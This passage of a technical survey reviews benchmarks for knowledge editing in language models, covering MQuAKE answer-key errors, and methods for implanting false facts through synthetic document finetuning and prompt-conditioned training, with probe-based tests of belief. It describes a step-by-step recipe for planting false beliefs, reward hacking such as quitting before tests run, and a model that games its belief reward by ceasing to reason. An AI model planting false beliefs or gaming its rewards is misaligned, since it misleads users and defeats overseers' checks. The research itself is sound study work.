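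The same filters would work for editing, with some changes. A dataset should drop chains whose first entity often appears with the old answer, because they can hide a successful edit, and chains whose first entity often appears with the new answer, because they can make a failed edit look successful. Removing the first entity from the question would be even more useful after an edit. If the edited model answers "Taloga" when asked for the capital of "the country to which the person belonged", then its giving the same answer for Lou Pearlman is not evidence that it used any fact about him.

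## Audits of the benchmark datasets

The answer key for MQuAKE, a multi-hop benchmark, contains many errors. In *MQuAKE-Remastered*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that up to 33% or 76% of the dataset's questions and answers are corrupted, depending on which part researchers use and how many edits they make at once. The team also suspects that the designers of several editing systems fitted their methods to the dataset.

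### Five kinds of error

A case is one MQuAKE chain with its edits, questions and answers. In a test with many edits, researchers choose some cases to edit and give the system all the edits from those cases together. The remaining cases keep their old answers.

The most common error is that an edit from one case changes the right answer to an unedited case. The example in the audit concerns the Indian actor Kamal Haasan:

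1. Case 126 asks for the continent of the country where Haasan holds citizenship. He is Indian, so the answer is Asia.
2. Case 482 asks for the capital of the same country. The answer is New Delhi.
3. Researchers choose case 482 for editing but not case 126. The edit makes Haasan a citizen of the United States.
4. A system that has learned this fact should now answer "North America" to case 126.
5. The key for case 126 still gives "Asia", so the system loses the point. A system that ignored the edit would get it.

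One case's edit can also make another case's listed answer wrong when both edits are applied. Case 1570 asks who created the official language of the city where the Finnish politician Matti Vanhanen worked, which is Helsinki. Its edit makes Black Speech the official language of Helsinki, so the answer becomes J. R. R. Tolkien. Case 1968 asks the same question about the city where the games studio Housemarque has its headquarters, which is also Helsinki. Its edit makes William Shakespeare the creator of Finnish, and the listed answer is "Shakespeare". But with both edits in place, the official language of Helsinki is Black Speech, so the correct answer to case 1968 is Tolkien.

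The table shows how often these two errors occur in the 3,000-case set, using counts from Zhong, Lu and colleagues. The percentages are shares of the unedited and edited cases, respectively.

| Cases edited | Unedited cases affected | Edited cases affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 2,013 (69%) | 14 (14%) |
| 1,000 | 1,772 (89%) | 265 (27%) |
| 2,000 | 910 (91%) | 619 (31%) |
| 3,000 | none left | 998 (33%) |

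Editing only 100 cases affects 67% of the whole set, because many chains pass through the same few facts. For instance, two of the sample questions that Zhong, Wu and colleagues print from MQuAKE, one about Gordon Moore and one about watchOS, end at the capital of the United States. In the temporal set, MQuAKE-T, 100 edited cases affect 1,421 of 1,868 cases, or 76%. That set has only 96 different edits, according to Gu, Zhou and colleagues, so most edited cases share their edit with many others.

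These counts probably overstate the number of wrong answers. The program behind them flags a case if another case's edit changes any fact in the first case's chain, even if the final answer stays the same. If the edit had made Haasan Japanese, for example, the program would still have flagged case 126, but "Asia" would have been right.

The other three kinds of error don't depend on how the cases interact through their chains:

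- **Conflicting edits.** One case has Nintendo produce the Ford Mustang, and two others have Fiat produce it. These three are the only such cases in the 3,000-case set.
- **Missing hops.** Case 546 is about the religion of the theologian Albert Mohler's employer, but all three versions of the question ask about Mohler's own religion. An edit to his employer should therefore make no difference to the answer, although the key changes. The audit counts 672 cases like this, plus 233 in the temporal set.
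- **Duplicates.** Four cases in each set repeat another case's starting subject, chain, edits and answer, so they count the same result twice.

Zhong, Lu and colleagues looked for missing hops by searching the questions for synonyms of each relation. A list of synonyms can't cover every wording, so some of the 672 questions may express the hop in other words.

### Which published scores are affected

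The largest figures in the audit, 67% and 76%, concern unedited cases, but MQuAKE's creators and most later researchers tested only edited cases, so their scores can't contain this error. Cases also can't interfere with each other when researchers insert one case's edits at a time, as in the experiment where ROME scored 7.4%. Interference affects published scores most when a system receives the edits from thousands of cases at once, because up to a third of the answers may then be wrong. Missing hops can affect any of these tests.

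Zhong, Lu and colleagues argue that researchers should test unedited cases too, since a system could handle edited facts well but get everything else wrong. MeLLo, which looks up edits in an external list, failed in this way on a question about the capital of the country where the film *Premam* originated. The model correctly answered India to the first subquestion, but the search returned an edit placing the origin of Carnatic music in Poland, and the model's next subquestion was about the capital of Poland. Testing only edited cases would miss this failure, but testing both kinds with the original answer key would penalise systems for applying edits correctly. The key therefore needs repair even though few published scores contain the most common error.

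### Repairing the answer key

Zhong, Lu and colleagues removed the duplicates, made the conflicting edits agree, and used Llama-3.1-405B to rewrite all the questions. They couldn't remove the interference between cases without losing much of the dataset, so for each question they hide the edits that interfere with it, which they call masking.

Let $B$ be the list of all edits in the test. For case $c$, let $H_c$ be the subject and relation pairs in its correct chain, and $E_c$ the edits that belong to the case, if it is an edited one. When the system answers the question for case $c$, it can look up only

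$$B_c = \{(s,r,o^*) \in B : (s,r) \notin H_c\} \cup E_c .$$

The list leaves out Haasan's American citizenship for the question about his continent but includes it for the question about his country's capital. A four-hop question loses at most four edits from a list of up to several thousand, so the search remains about as hard as before.

Masking works for systems that keep their edits in a list, but not for ROME or MEMIT. Those methods write all the edits into one set of weights, so a researcher can't hide one edit for a single question. Editing a fresh copy of the model for each question would defeat the purpose of testing many edits together. For these methods, Zhong, Lu and colleagues selected a subset of the full dataset, 6,334 cases whose edits never interfere, so the same edited model can answer all the questions.

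This selection changes what the dataset tests. An edit from another case can interfere only with facts that a case leaves unedited, so it can't affect chains in which every fact is edited. The smaller set keeps all 3,668 of these chains but none of the 441 four-hop chains with a single edit. Fully edited chains make up 58% of the smaller set, compared with 40% of the repaired full dataset. They can't test whether a model combines a new fact with what it already knew, which was the main reason to use multi-hop questions. Their final answer is also always an edit target, as in the Taloga example, which makes them easier to pass without reasoning.

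### What a better key does to the scores

The audit also introduces GWalk, an editing system that uses a list of edits, as MeLLo does, but stores them as a graph of triples rather than as sentences. The model breaks the question into a subject and a series of relations, such as "citizenship" and then "official language". At each step, GWalk searches the graph for the current subject and relation. If it finds a close enough match, it uses the edited object. Otherwise, the model answers from its own knowledge.

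The table gives accuracy in percent with Vicuna-7B. For the 3,000-case set, 1,000 cases were edited and all 3,000 were tested. For the temporal set, all cases were edited.

| System | 3,000 cases, original | 3,000 cases, repaired | Temporal, original | Temporal, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 14.4 | 14.63 | 30.84 | 44.37 |
| GWalk | 36.07 | 57.37 | 46.41 | 54.88 |

On the 3,000-case set, correcting the answer key raises GWalk's lead from about 22 points to 43. The faulty key had obscured much of the difference between the two systems because it marked some answers wrong when they correctly used an edit. Such errors lower the score of a system that usually finds the right edit much more than the score of one that rarely does, which may even gain points when it ignores an edit and gives the old answer.

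On the temporal set, however, the weaker system, MeLLo, gained more, and GWalk's lead shrank from 16 points to 11. Interference can't explain this, because it affects only one case when all the temporal cases are edited. The gain must come mainly from the rewritten questions, which may have been easier for MeLLo to break into steps. So the repaired scores partly reflect clearer wording as well as a correct answer key.

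In separate tests of each repair, GWalk with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 39.57% on the original dataset under the usual procedure, with all 3,000 cases edited. Removing the interference between edited cases raised the score to 71.36%. Rewriting the questions alone raised it to 45.1%, but all the repairs together gave 71.53%, so the new wording added almost nothing once the interference was gone. Zhong, Lu and colleagues updated the dataset again after these experiments and warn that results on the published version may differ slightly.

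### Were the systems fitted to the dataset?

The audit's abstract says that many methods "try to overfit the original MQuAKE" by exploiting its peculiarities. The paper itself is more cautious. It describes the practice as often coincidental and gives three reasons for suspicion:

- MQuAKE's chains come from Wikidata, and two systems, RAE and GLAME, use Wikidata as an external source of facts.
- PokeMQA trains its classifier, which decides whether an edit bears on a subquestion, on the 6,218 cases of the full dataset that aren't in the 3,000-case test set.
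- The whole dataset has only 37 relations, so training and test cases ask for the same kinds of fact.

Zhong, Lu and colleagues write that it "remains to be confirmed" whether either the shared source or the overlapping training data gives a system an advantage specific to this dataset. What they do show is how PokeMQA performed when they divided the 6,334-case set into a training split and a test split. These are the percentages of edited cases that each system answered correctly with all edits in place:

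| System and model | Training split | Test split |
|---|---|---|
| PokeMQA, Vicuna-7B | 30.82 | 3.25 |
| PokeMQA, Mistral-7B | 27.41 | 3.99 |
| GWalk, Vicuna-7B | 62.11 | 44.64 |
| GWalk, Mistral-7B | 57.74 | 47.49 |
| MeLLo, Vicuna-7B | 7.72 | 4.58 |
| MeLLo, Mistral-7B | 24.90 | 13.29 |

GWalk and MeLLo don't train on either split, yet they also scored higher on the training split, so its questions must be easier. But MeLLo's training-split score was less than twice its test score, while PokeMQA's was seven to nine times its test score. PokeMQA's classifier evidently did much better on edits it had seen in training.

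The fall to 3.25% doesn't establish that PokeMQA's published scores came from overlap between its training and test data. Gu, Zhou and colleagues removed every training edit that shared its subject and relation with a fact in the test sets, so their classifier had never seen the test edits. The system still scored 31.6% with Vicuna-7B and all edits in the list. Unfamiliar edits alone can't explain the fall, so something else about the training or the test cases must have differed. The training and test data in the original experiment still share relations, so a better test would train the classifier on 30 of the 37 relations and test it on the other seven.

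PokeMQA also uses Wikidata, but only to tell the model what type of entity the question is about, as in "Messi, a human". That can help a model break up the question, but it reveals little about the answer. RAE and GLAME are more suspect because they use the Wikidata graph to help find conflicts with edits. Running them with a different source of facts would show how much they depend on Wikidata.

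The auditors have a competing system, GWalk, but some of them also worked on the systems they criticise. The lead author, Shaochen Zhong, co-wrote RAE, and two other team members co-wrote PokeMQA. Their claim that GWalk exploits nothing peculiar to MQuAKE is true only in a narrow sense. GWalk is designed for questions that break down into a subject and a series of relations, and every MQuAKE question does, because ChatGPT wrote it from such a series. GWalk also beat MeLLo on RippleEdits, but that dataset is built from triples too. Zhong, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that many real questions, such as which Marvel actor's first and last names begin with the same letter, don't have this form, and that nobody knows how these systems would handle them.

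### Two other corrections of MQuAKE

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DeepEdit*, had already found the 998 edited cases whose answers other edits can change. They simply deleted them, which left a set of 2,002 cases called MQuAKE-2002. They also made MQuAKE-Hard, which has 429 four-hop chains with all four facts edited. Both sets accompanied a new editing system, DeepEdit, which builds an answer one step at a time and checks each step for relevance and for conflict with the edits. These are its results and MeLLo's on GPT-3.5, in percent:

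| System | Edits available from | Original 3,000 | MQuAKE-2002 | MQuAKE-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 100 cases | 29.9 | 31.2 | 3.7 |
| DeepEdit | 100 cases | 47.2 | 60.1 | 51.3 |
| MeLLo | all cases | 20.0 | 25.1 | 1.6 |
| DeepEdit | all cases | 38.0 | 53.7 | 48.0 |

Deleting the faulty cases widens DeepEdit's lead from 18 points to 29 when all edits are available. The lead widens slightly more, from 17 points to 29, when only 100 cases supply edits, even though the audit found interference in just 14 of 100 edited cases at that size. Much of the change must therefore come from which cases remain, rather than from a faulty key that had hidden a real difference. The deletion reduced the average chain from 3.0 hops to 2.7 and raised the average number of edits from 2.0 to 2.2, so a larger part of each chain is edited.

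DeepEdit chooses an edited fact over the model's own knowledge whenever both could serve as the next step. On MQuAKE-Hard, where every step is an edit, this choice is always right, and DeepEdit scores higher than on the supposedly easier original set. Wang and colleagues also use examples from MQuAKE in the prompts for their checks. A set in which every fact is edited can't reveal the harm of favoring edits too strongly, though none of this makes their results false.

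Zhong, Wu and colleagues revised the 3,000-case set in 2024 so that each pair of subject and relation has at most one object once all the edits are in place. This removes both the interference between edited cases and the conflicting edits, a problem they thank Shaochen Zhong for pointing out. The audit found that the revised set still has 17 duplicates and 633 questions with a missing hop, and that when 1,000 cases are edited, 53% of the set consists of unedited cases that an edit affects. The revised set has 729 four-hop chains instead of 1,000.

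The audit concludes that this version offers nothing that the audit's own 3,000-case set doesn't. That overlooks an advantage for weight editing. A researcher can write all of this version's edits into a single model without masking, and the edits don't contradict one another as long as the test covers only edited cases. This version is a reasonable choice for that purpose, apart from its faulty questions.

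Researchers have been slow to settle on one version of MQuAKE. *CaKE* (2025) reports results on both the original and corrected sets, which makes comparison possible. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* tests on the 3,000-case set and states that this set shares no data with the full MQuAKE-CF. But the smaller set is a sample of the full one, so anyone who trains on the full set has to remove the test cases first.

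### zsRE, CounterFact and update datasets

Papers about editing methods report most of the known faults in zsRE and CounterFact, in their notes on data preparation. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) reports that some of the 29,086 zsRE records collected for the study state the same fact in different words. If all of them are inserted at once, the edit from one record can closely match the test question of another, so a method may pass the generalisation test without generalising. The researchers warn that this overlap may inflate scores but don't measure by how much. They kept one record per subject, which left 19,964, and replaced zsRE's poor rewordings with ten new ones per fact, written by a language model. Keeping one record per subject also removes different facts about the same subject, which could have shown whether one edit damages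 another.

CounterFact has contradictory records. The MEMIT paper filtered them out before inserting thousands of edits at once, which reduced the dataset from 21,919 records to 20,877. As with MQuAKE, the contradictions are harmless when researchers make one edit at a time. RippleEdits has the same weakness on a smaller scale. When Zhong, Lu and colleagues converted it for use with many edits at once, they had to resolve 23 conflicting edits and 124 cases of interference. Pohl and colleagues tested RippleEdits with 16 edits at a time, but the dataset has so few conflicts that their scores were probably little affected.

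A dataset can also be consistent but unrealistic. *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (2025) criticises earlier datasets of knowledge updates for mostly swapping one name, number or place for another, and for often altering facts that can't change in reality. CounterFact's edit to Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue has both problems, and correcting an answer key wouldn't fix either of them.

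## Tests of how deeply a fact is believed, and what happens when a model is trained on them

A corrected answer key doesn't help if a model can pass the questions without having learned the fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used many kinds of test to examine how far an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They call this belief depth and divide it into generality (whether the model uses the fact in tasks that involve it only indirectly), robustness (whether the belief holds up under scrutiny and argument) and internal representation (whether the fact looks like ordinary knowledge inside the model).

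### Twenty-four false facts and three ways to implant them

The facts come in four grades of plausibility. The knowledge cutoff is the date on which the model's training data ends.

| Grade | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete seals its own cracks by absorbing methane |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | In August 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution |
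| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

One of the egregious facts is that professional bakers heat the oven to 450°F for cakes, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

Slocum and colleagues implanted each fact separately in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and compared three methods. The simplest was to state the fact in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive versions, and they kept the one that worked best. They also used AlphaEdit. The remaining method was synthetic document finetuning, which they carried out in these steps:

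1. Write a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the fact is true.
2. Have a language model list types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and then ideas for each type.
3. Have it write 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, then criticise and revise them.
4. Put a marker at the start of every document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages.
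5. Train Llama to predict the text, leaving the marker out of the loss.

A model trained without the web pages and the marker tends to bring up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations. Adding the marker teaches it to mention the fact mainly when the marker is present. The documents for one fact cost about $80.

Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents. Consistency with the universe context and direct statements of the fact strengthened belief a lot, but realism hardly mattered. Even labeling every document as synthetic and meant to make models believe something false weakened belief only in the egregious facts. Training the model on chats in which a system prompt told it to pretend did not produce belief, since the model stopped asserting the fact as soon as they removed that prompt.

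### What the universe context settles

Hase and colleagues objected that a lone false fact leaves its consequences open. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, a year on Earth might have a different length, or some other mechanism might keep it the same. The universe context can specify which. The context for the Kansas vote gives the result as 52% to 48% and adds that a six-week abortion ban took effect at once, so a question about Kansas abortion law after the vote has a right answer.

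The drawback is that the model then learns some of the consequences directly from the documents. In another universe context, an invented Dr. Elena Marconi discovers that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios, and a hedge fund uses the idea to improve its predictions by 23%. When asked whether finance students should study psychology, the fine-tuned model answered yes and cited both Marconi and the 23%. A model that had only memorised an edit prompt couldn't have applied the story to a new question, but most of the fine-tuned model's argument was already in the documents. A universe context also specifies only the consequences its writer thought of.

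### Using the fact without being asked about it

The generality tests for the cake fact don't mention 450°F. The model has to write code for a smart oven, advise on temperature safety in commercial bakeries, or make Fermi estimates (rough calculations from plausible assumptions). For example, Slocum and colleagues ask it to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

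Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted the false world, fitted the true one, or was ambiguous. Ambiguous responses didn't count, so the scores are shares of the clear answers and can hide differences in how often models answer clearly. On open questions about events after the cutoff, the fine-tuned model declined to answer 20% of the time, compared with 50% for the unedited model.

AlphaEdit did badly on every part of belief depth. The other two methods differed mainly in robustness:

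| Test | Prompting | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks | High, except for egregious facts | High, except for egregious facts |
| Causal implications and Fermi estimates | High | High |
| Instruction to doubt what it was taught | Large drop | Slight drop |
| Finding the error in a text that states the fact | Often finds it | Usually misses it, except for the least plausible facts |
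| Four-turn debate with another model | Often gives in | Holds out on most facts |
| Standard truth probe | Reads the fact as true, except for the most egregious | Reads the fact as true, except for the most egregious |

Prompting scores well on tests of generality because the fact stays in the model's context throughout, so these tests can't show that the model's stored knowledge has changed.

The variety of the documents had a large effect on generality. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different instructions were used to generate them. At the lowest setting, all the documents were paraphrases of the universe context. More variety barely changed scores on direct questions but greatly improved scores on indirect ones. Someone tuning the method only on direct questions would have seen little reason to vary the documents.

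### Scrutiny and argument

In one robustness test, the system prompt tells the model that it has just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. In the published example about Kansas, the model trained on documents still answered that the amendment had passed. The prompted model and the one edited with AlphaEdit answered that it had failed.

This test puts prompting at a disadvantage because the prompted model gets two conflicting instructions, one that supports the fact and another that tells it to doubt what it was taught. It may simply follow the second. The model trained on synthetic documents gets only the instruction to doubt. The prompted model's collapse therefore confirms that a prompt leaves the old knowledge in place, but it is less informative as a comparison with training on synthetic documents. The debate is a better test because the opponent has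 to argue against the fact.

Some implanted beliefs depended on how the question was asked. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests that this sensitivity to context depends mostly on what the belief is about, rather than on how the model acquired it. If so, such failures may be due as much to the choice of fact as to the method used to implant it.

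Longer reasoning made almost no difference to whether models kept their implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. In one answer about cakes, it noted that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F. Models switched positions partway through their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. That may only mean that their training never rewarded them for questioning their beliefs.

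The model's belief in the implanted fact fell much further when a web search result described the true world in detail. But a result describing the false world shifted the *unedited* model's beliefs to a similar degree. Gu and colleagues' short passages had the same effect, so abandoning a fact after reading a contrary document is poor evidence that a model never believed it.

### What linear probes found

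A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. If $h$ is the state at the end of a statement, the probe estimates

$$P(\text{true}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on statements known to be true or false. Slocum and colleagues trained a standard probe on 200 general-knowledge statements and then applied it to pairs of statements about each implanted fact. They counted a pair only if the probe got both the wrong way round, calling the 450°F statement true and the 350°F statement false. Prompting and synthetic documents both produced high rates for most facts. Since prompted facts collapse under challenge, passing this probe can't be enough to establish belief.

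They also built a stricter test, the adversarial probe, which looks for any direction in the model's internal states that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics without implanting them. They trained each probe on 59 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified the egregious and subtle facts as false, but missed all the false events after the cutoff and three of the five before it.

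The model may still have believed the facts that the probe classified as false. Slocum and colleagues examined the probe with a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates an internal state into many features that people can often interpret. Some features that counted against truth responded to false claims, as they should, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios. Features that counted in favour of truth responded to words for what is normal or conventional. The synthetic documents contain words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may partly have picked up their style. Implanting true facts with the same kind of documents controls for some of this, but documents that present false facts may still contain more words of surprise than those that present true ones.

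### Whether the comparison was fair to AlphaEdit

AlphaEdit needs a subject, an old object and a new one. The central claim about cakes fits this form, with 350°F as the old object and 450°F as the new one, but several paragraphs of background don't. Slocum and colleagues split each universe context into clauses and had Claude 4 Sonnet turn every clause into an edit.

This loses a lot of the story. An edit that begins "The amendment passed by" doesn't identify the amendment, so the model can't connect it with the others. Adding the missing context makes the sentence longer and the key noisy, because AlphaEdit takes its key from the last token of the subject, where the internal state also reflects all the words before it. Slocum and colleagues tried several rewrites of every claim but found no consistent gain. They also describe changing a single layer, whereas MEMIT, which AlphaEdit builds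 on, spreads its changes over several.

AlphaEdit is the wrong tool for implanting a whole story, and the comparison is fair for someone who wants to do that. But the comparison is weaker evidence about whether locate-then-edit methods can install a single fact. To test that, researchers could choose facts that fit a triple, confirm that AlphaEdit's edits work on the prompts used to make them, and write synthetic documents about only those facts. The amount of text would still differ enormously, since 40,000 documents contain about 20 million tokens. The paraphrase experiment suggests that this difference matters, because fine-tuning also generalised poorly when its documents were all alike.

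### Belief and pretence

A model can act as if a fact were true because it is role-playing. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this with four earlier measures of belief, from which Slocum and colleagues took some of theirs. A system prompt instructed Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that honey spoils quickly. The model scored 100% on all four measures, and almost 100% when the prompt also included the true fact or a warning about false fine-tuning. A model told to pretend is a clear case of not believing, so those measures can't distinguish belief from role-play.

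Slocum and colleagues tried a similar prompt and got a different result. Their pretending model did well on ordinary questions but much worse when told to scrutinise its answers. The facts and the exact wording differed between the two experiments, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

The post also proposed using harmful facts, on the theory that a model trained to avoid harm will stop pretending when someone could get hurt. The implanted claim was that bleach is a good sports drink, and the test questions came from a user who planned to drink some. No method scored above 20%, and the pretending prompt scored highest. One commenter suspected that the synthetic documents had contradicted themselves, since the fine-tuned model did poorly on ordinary questions too. The version by Slocum and colleagues worked better. In scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real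 harm, the pretending model asserted subtle falsehoods and false events from before the cutoff much less often than the model trained on documents. This is some of their best evidence for belief, because the scenarios contain no instruction to doubt the fact.

### Beliefs that pass the tests but don't carry over

Later studies that used the same recipe had mixed results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) implanted beliefs about which behaviour earns a reward, using about 4,600 documents for each belief. The beliefs appeared reliably in answers to direct questions but often not in practical tasks. The researchers then dropped the marker and the web pages, since a model that learns to recall a fact after a marker may not recall it without one. Slocum and colleagues had found that including the marker and web pages hardly reduced belief, but they used almost nine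 times as many documents.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports a more serious failure. The paper studies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task, for example by quitting a program before its tests run. Models that learn to do this can start misbehaving in unrelated settings. Telling the model during training that the hacks are acceptable prevents this wider misbehavior. Jose and Stastny tested whether a belief implanted beforehand would work as well as the instruction.

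After training on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws, Llama 3.3 70B passed tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, including adversarial prompts and debates. But after it learned to hack on 103 coding problems, it misbehaved more than a model that had never seen the documents. Average misalignment scores, where higher is worse, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four training runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without them. When the prompt included the instruction, scores were close to those of models that never learned to hack.

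Synthetic documents can influence later training in other cases. When Jose and Stastny used them to link reward hacking with particular ethical views, the models adopted those views after learning to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that the method can add a new association but does not easily override an existing one. They suggest using the documents' effect on later training as a measure of belief.

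This case differs from the cake example because whether reward hacking is acceptable is a value judgement, and Slocum and colleagues had limited their claims to isolated facts. The documents also caused some misalignment before the coding training began, and they may have strengthened the association they were supposed to break. Even so, a model passed almost all the behavioural tests and then generalised in the opposite direction from what its stated belief would suggest.

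### A model that accepts any fact in its prompt

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for every set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe whatever fact appears inside a "facts" tag in its prompt, a method they call prompt-conditioned finetuning. Each training example is a fact in the tag followed by a document that takes the fact for granted, and the model learns to predict the document. After training on many facts, the model should treat a new fact in the tag as something it already knew.

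A response counts as belief only if it acts on the fact and never mentions the tag or the prompt, even in its written reasoning. With Qwen3-8B, the belief rate on unseen facts was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 facts, the rate rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in training facts.

Much of the early jump may be a change in how the model talks about the fact. Even before training, the model sometimes acted on the fact in the tag, but it nearly always named the prompt as its source, which counts as a failure. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of new ones, but it passed at most 20% of the time because it usually cited the prompt.

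The test facts also resemble the training facts, because the same language model wrote both. Sutradhar and Roger therefore tested the model on 50 false claims from two public datasets, FEVER and RippleEdits. The belief rate after training on 100 facts was about 0.16 on these outside claims and 0.54 on their own unseen facts. (The 0.54 is lower than the 0.65 above, so the two counts can't be identical.) After training on 4,000 facts, the rates were about 0.6 and 0.76. The model learns something general, but when it has trained on only a few facts, testing it on others from the same source greatly overstates how much it has learned.

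Prompt-conditioned finetuning does less damage than implanting one fact at a time. Sutradhar and Roger measured how much more probability a model assigns to a real thing being real than to an invented one being real, using pairs such as the mineral olivine and the made-up "orrenite". The difference was 0.94 for the original model, 0.84 after prompt-conditioned finetuning and 0.62 on average for models trained on documents about one false fact. *What happens when you train models on false facts* found a similar effect in an 8-billion-parameter model. The gap between its scores for true and false statements shrank from 0.88 to 0.78 after training on the cake fact, and to 0.67 after training on the claim that arithmetic varies from place to place. Belief depth doesn't measure this damage, so a method could score well on it while making a model more likely to accept other false claims.

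### Rewarding part of the measure

Sutradhar and Roger next used reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing its prompt. A judge read each response, including the reasoning, and gave a reward of 1 if the model acted on the fact without naming the tag or the system prompt as its source, and 0 otherwise. This reward used the same criterion as their belief rate, applied to training facts.

Early versions of the reward failed. One gave credit for referring to the prompt indirectly. The belief rate reached 0.95, but on direct questions 78% to 93% of the responses that accepted the fact also cited the prompt. In another run, with a higher learning rate, the model stopped reasoning almost entirely and achieved a belief rate of 1.0. That score isn't evidence of belief, because the model wrote almost no reasoning in which it could have mentioned the prompt. The final version added ordinary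 questions and rewarded the model for answering them as the original model would, which discouraged this collapse.

Training on the measure improved many related scores, but not every kind of robustness. The final model matched per-fact finetuning on some of the generality tests. Its belief rate on outside claims was between 0.74 and 1.00, depending on the model family and dataset. It maintained 55% of facts when a user twice insisted that they were wrong, up from 47% before reinforcement learning. But belief fell slightly on questions that presupposed the true fact, and per-fact finetuning still scored higher in every category.

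Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that the extra training makes their evaluations "harder to trust", since the model might have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more than before. Asking new questions about new facts only partly solves this, because a habit of not mentioning the tag would carry over to those questions as easily as a belief would.

### A measure from the inner layers

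Their answer was to look for signs of disbelief inside the model, using a measure that the reward didn't include. It relies on a Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. For each layer $l$, they fit a matrix $J_l$ that estimates how the internal state $h_l$ will affect the final layer, and then convert the result into words with the model's own output matrix $W$. The readout is the number of falsity-related words among the ten that score highest:

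$$F_l=\big|\,\text{top}_{10}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l)\big)\cap L\,\big|.$$

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step and $L$ is a list of 50 English and Chinese words such as "false", "mistaken" and "myth", along with their variants. The table gives averages over layers 16 to 28, measured just after the model reads the fact in the tag.

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words |
|---|---|---|
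| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned | False | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned | True | 0.010 |

The prompt-conditioned model registered a new falsehood in the tag almost exactly as it registered a truth. The model trained with reinforcement learning also showed little sign of falsity while answering. Refitting the lens to each trained model gave the same result, which addresses the worry that training had changed the internal states too much for a lens fitted to the original model to work.

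The absence of the word "false" from a model's readout is only weak evidence that the model believes a statement. When Sutradhar and Roger put well-known false statements in the system prompt without a tag, the readout for "false" was 1.74 in the original model and between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained models. With the tag, the trained models' readout fell to 0.01 or less. Training therefore made the models less responsive to falsehood in general, and the tag removed nearly all of the remaining response. A model that had learned not to evaluate tagged statements would produce the same numbers.

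The readout isn't fully independent of training either. The reward didn't include it, but the earlier stage trained the model on documents edited to remove hedging and references to the true fact. The lens estimates which words a state makes more likely, and this training directly discourages words like "mistaken" after the tag, so a low count could partly reflect the training.

Sutradhar and Roger also checked whether the readout predicts behaviour. In the model after reinforcement learning, facts that triggered more falsity words were less likely to survive a challenge, with a rank correlation of −0.37. Before reinforcement learning, the correlation was close to zero, at 0.03. A high readout is a useful warning, but a low one doesn't establish that the fact will survive a challenge.

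### What to keep out of training

These experiments suggest testing a method on facts it was not trained on, including some from a different source, because test facts from the same generator made training on 100 facts look far more effective than it was. Some kinds of question should also be new. Reinforcement learning raised belief on several tests but slightly lowered it on questions that presupposed the truth, and without those questions the drop would have gone unnoticed. At least one measure should be left out of the reward, because the belief rate of 1.0 from a model that had stopped reasoning would otherwise have looked like a success.

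A held-out measure also needs testing on cases with known answers. A model told to pretend should fail it, and a model asked about something it knows should pass. All four measures in the LessWrong post wrongly passed a pretending model, and the standard truth probe comes close to the same error because it labels facts as true even when they appear only in the prompt.

Methods can be overfitted to a measure that isn't in the training loss if researchers use it to choose between them. Slocum and colleagues refined their recipe on Llama 3 70B and kept the variants that scored best. The Llama family then showed the strongest belief of those they compared, while Gemma and Qwen 3 sometimes scored 20% lower on the harder questions. They say they can't tell whether beliefs are easier to implant in Llama or whether they had fitted the recipe to it. Jose and Stastny propose measuring the effect on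 later training, which would be harder to optimise in this way because every measurement requires another training run.

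## Edits tested in medicine, in code and over long series of updates

People who update a model usually want it to use the new knowledge in a task, such as answering a clinical question or writing a program. Their requests will rarely match the wording used in the edit. Tests built from such tasks are harder to pass if the model has only learned to link a name to an answer, but a model can also fail them for reasons unrelated to the fact.

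### Medical exam questions

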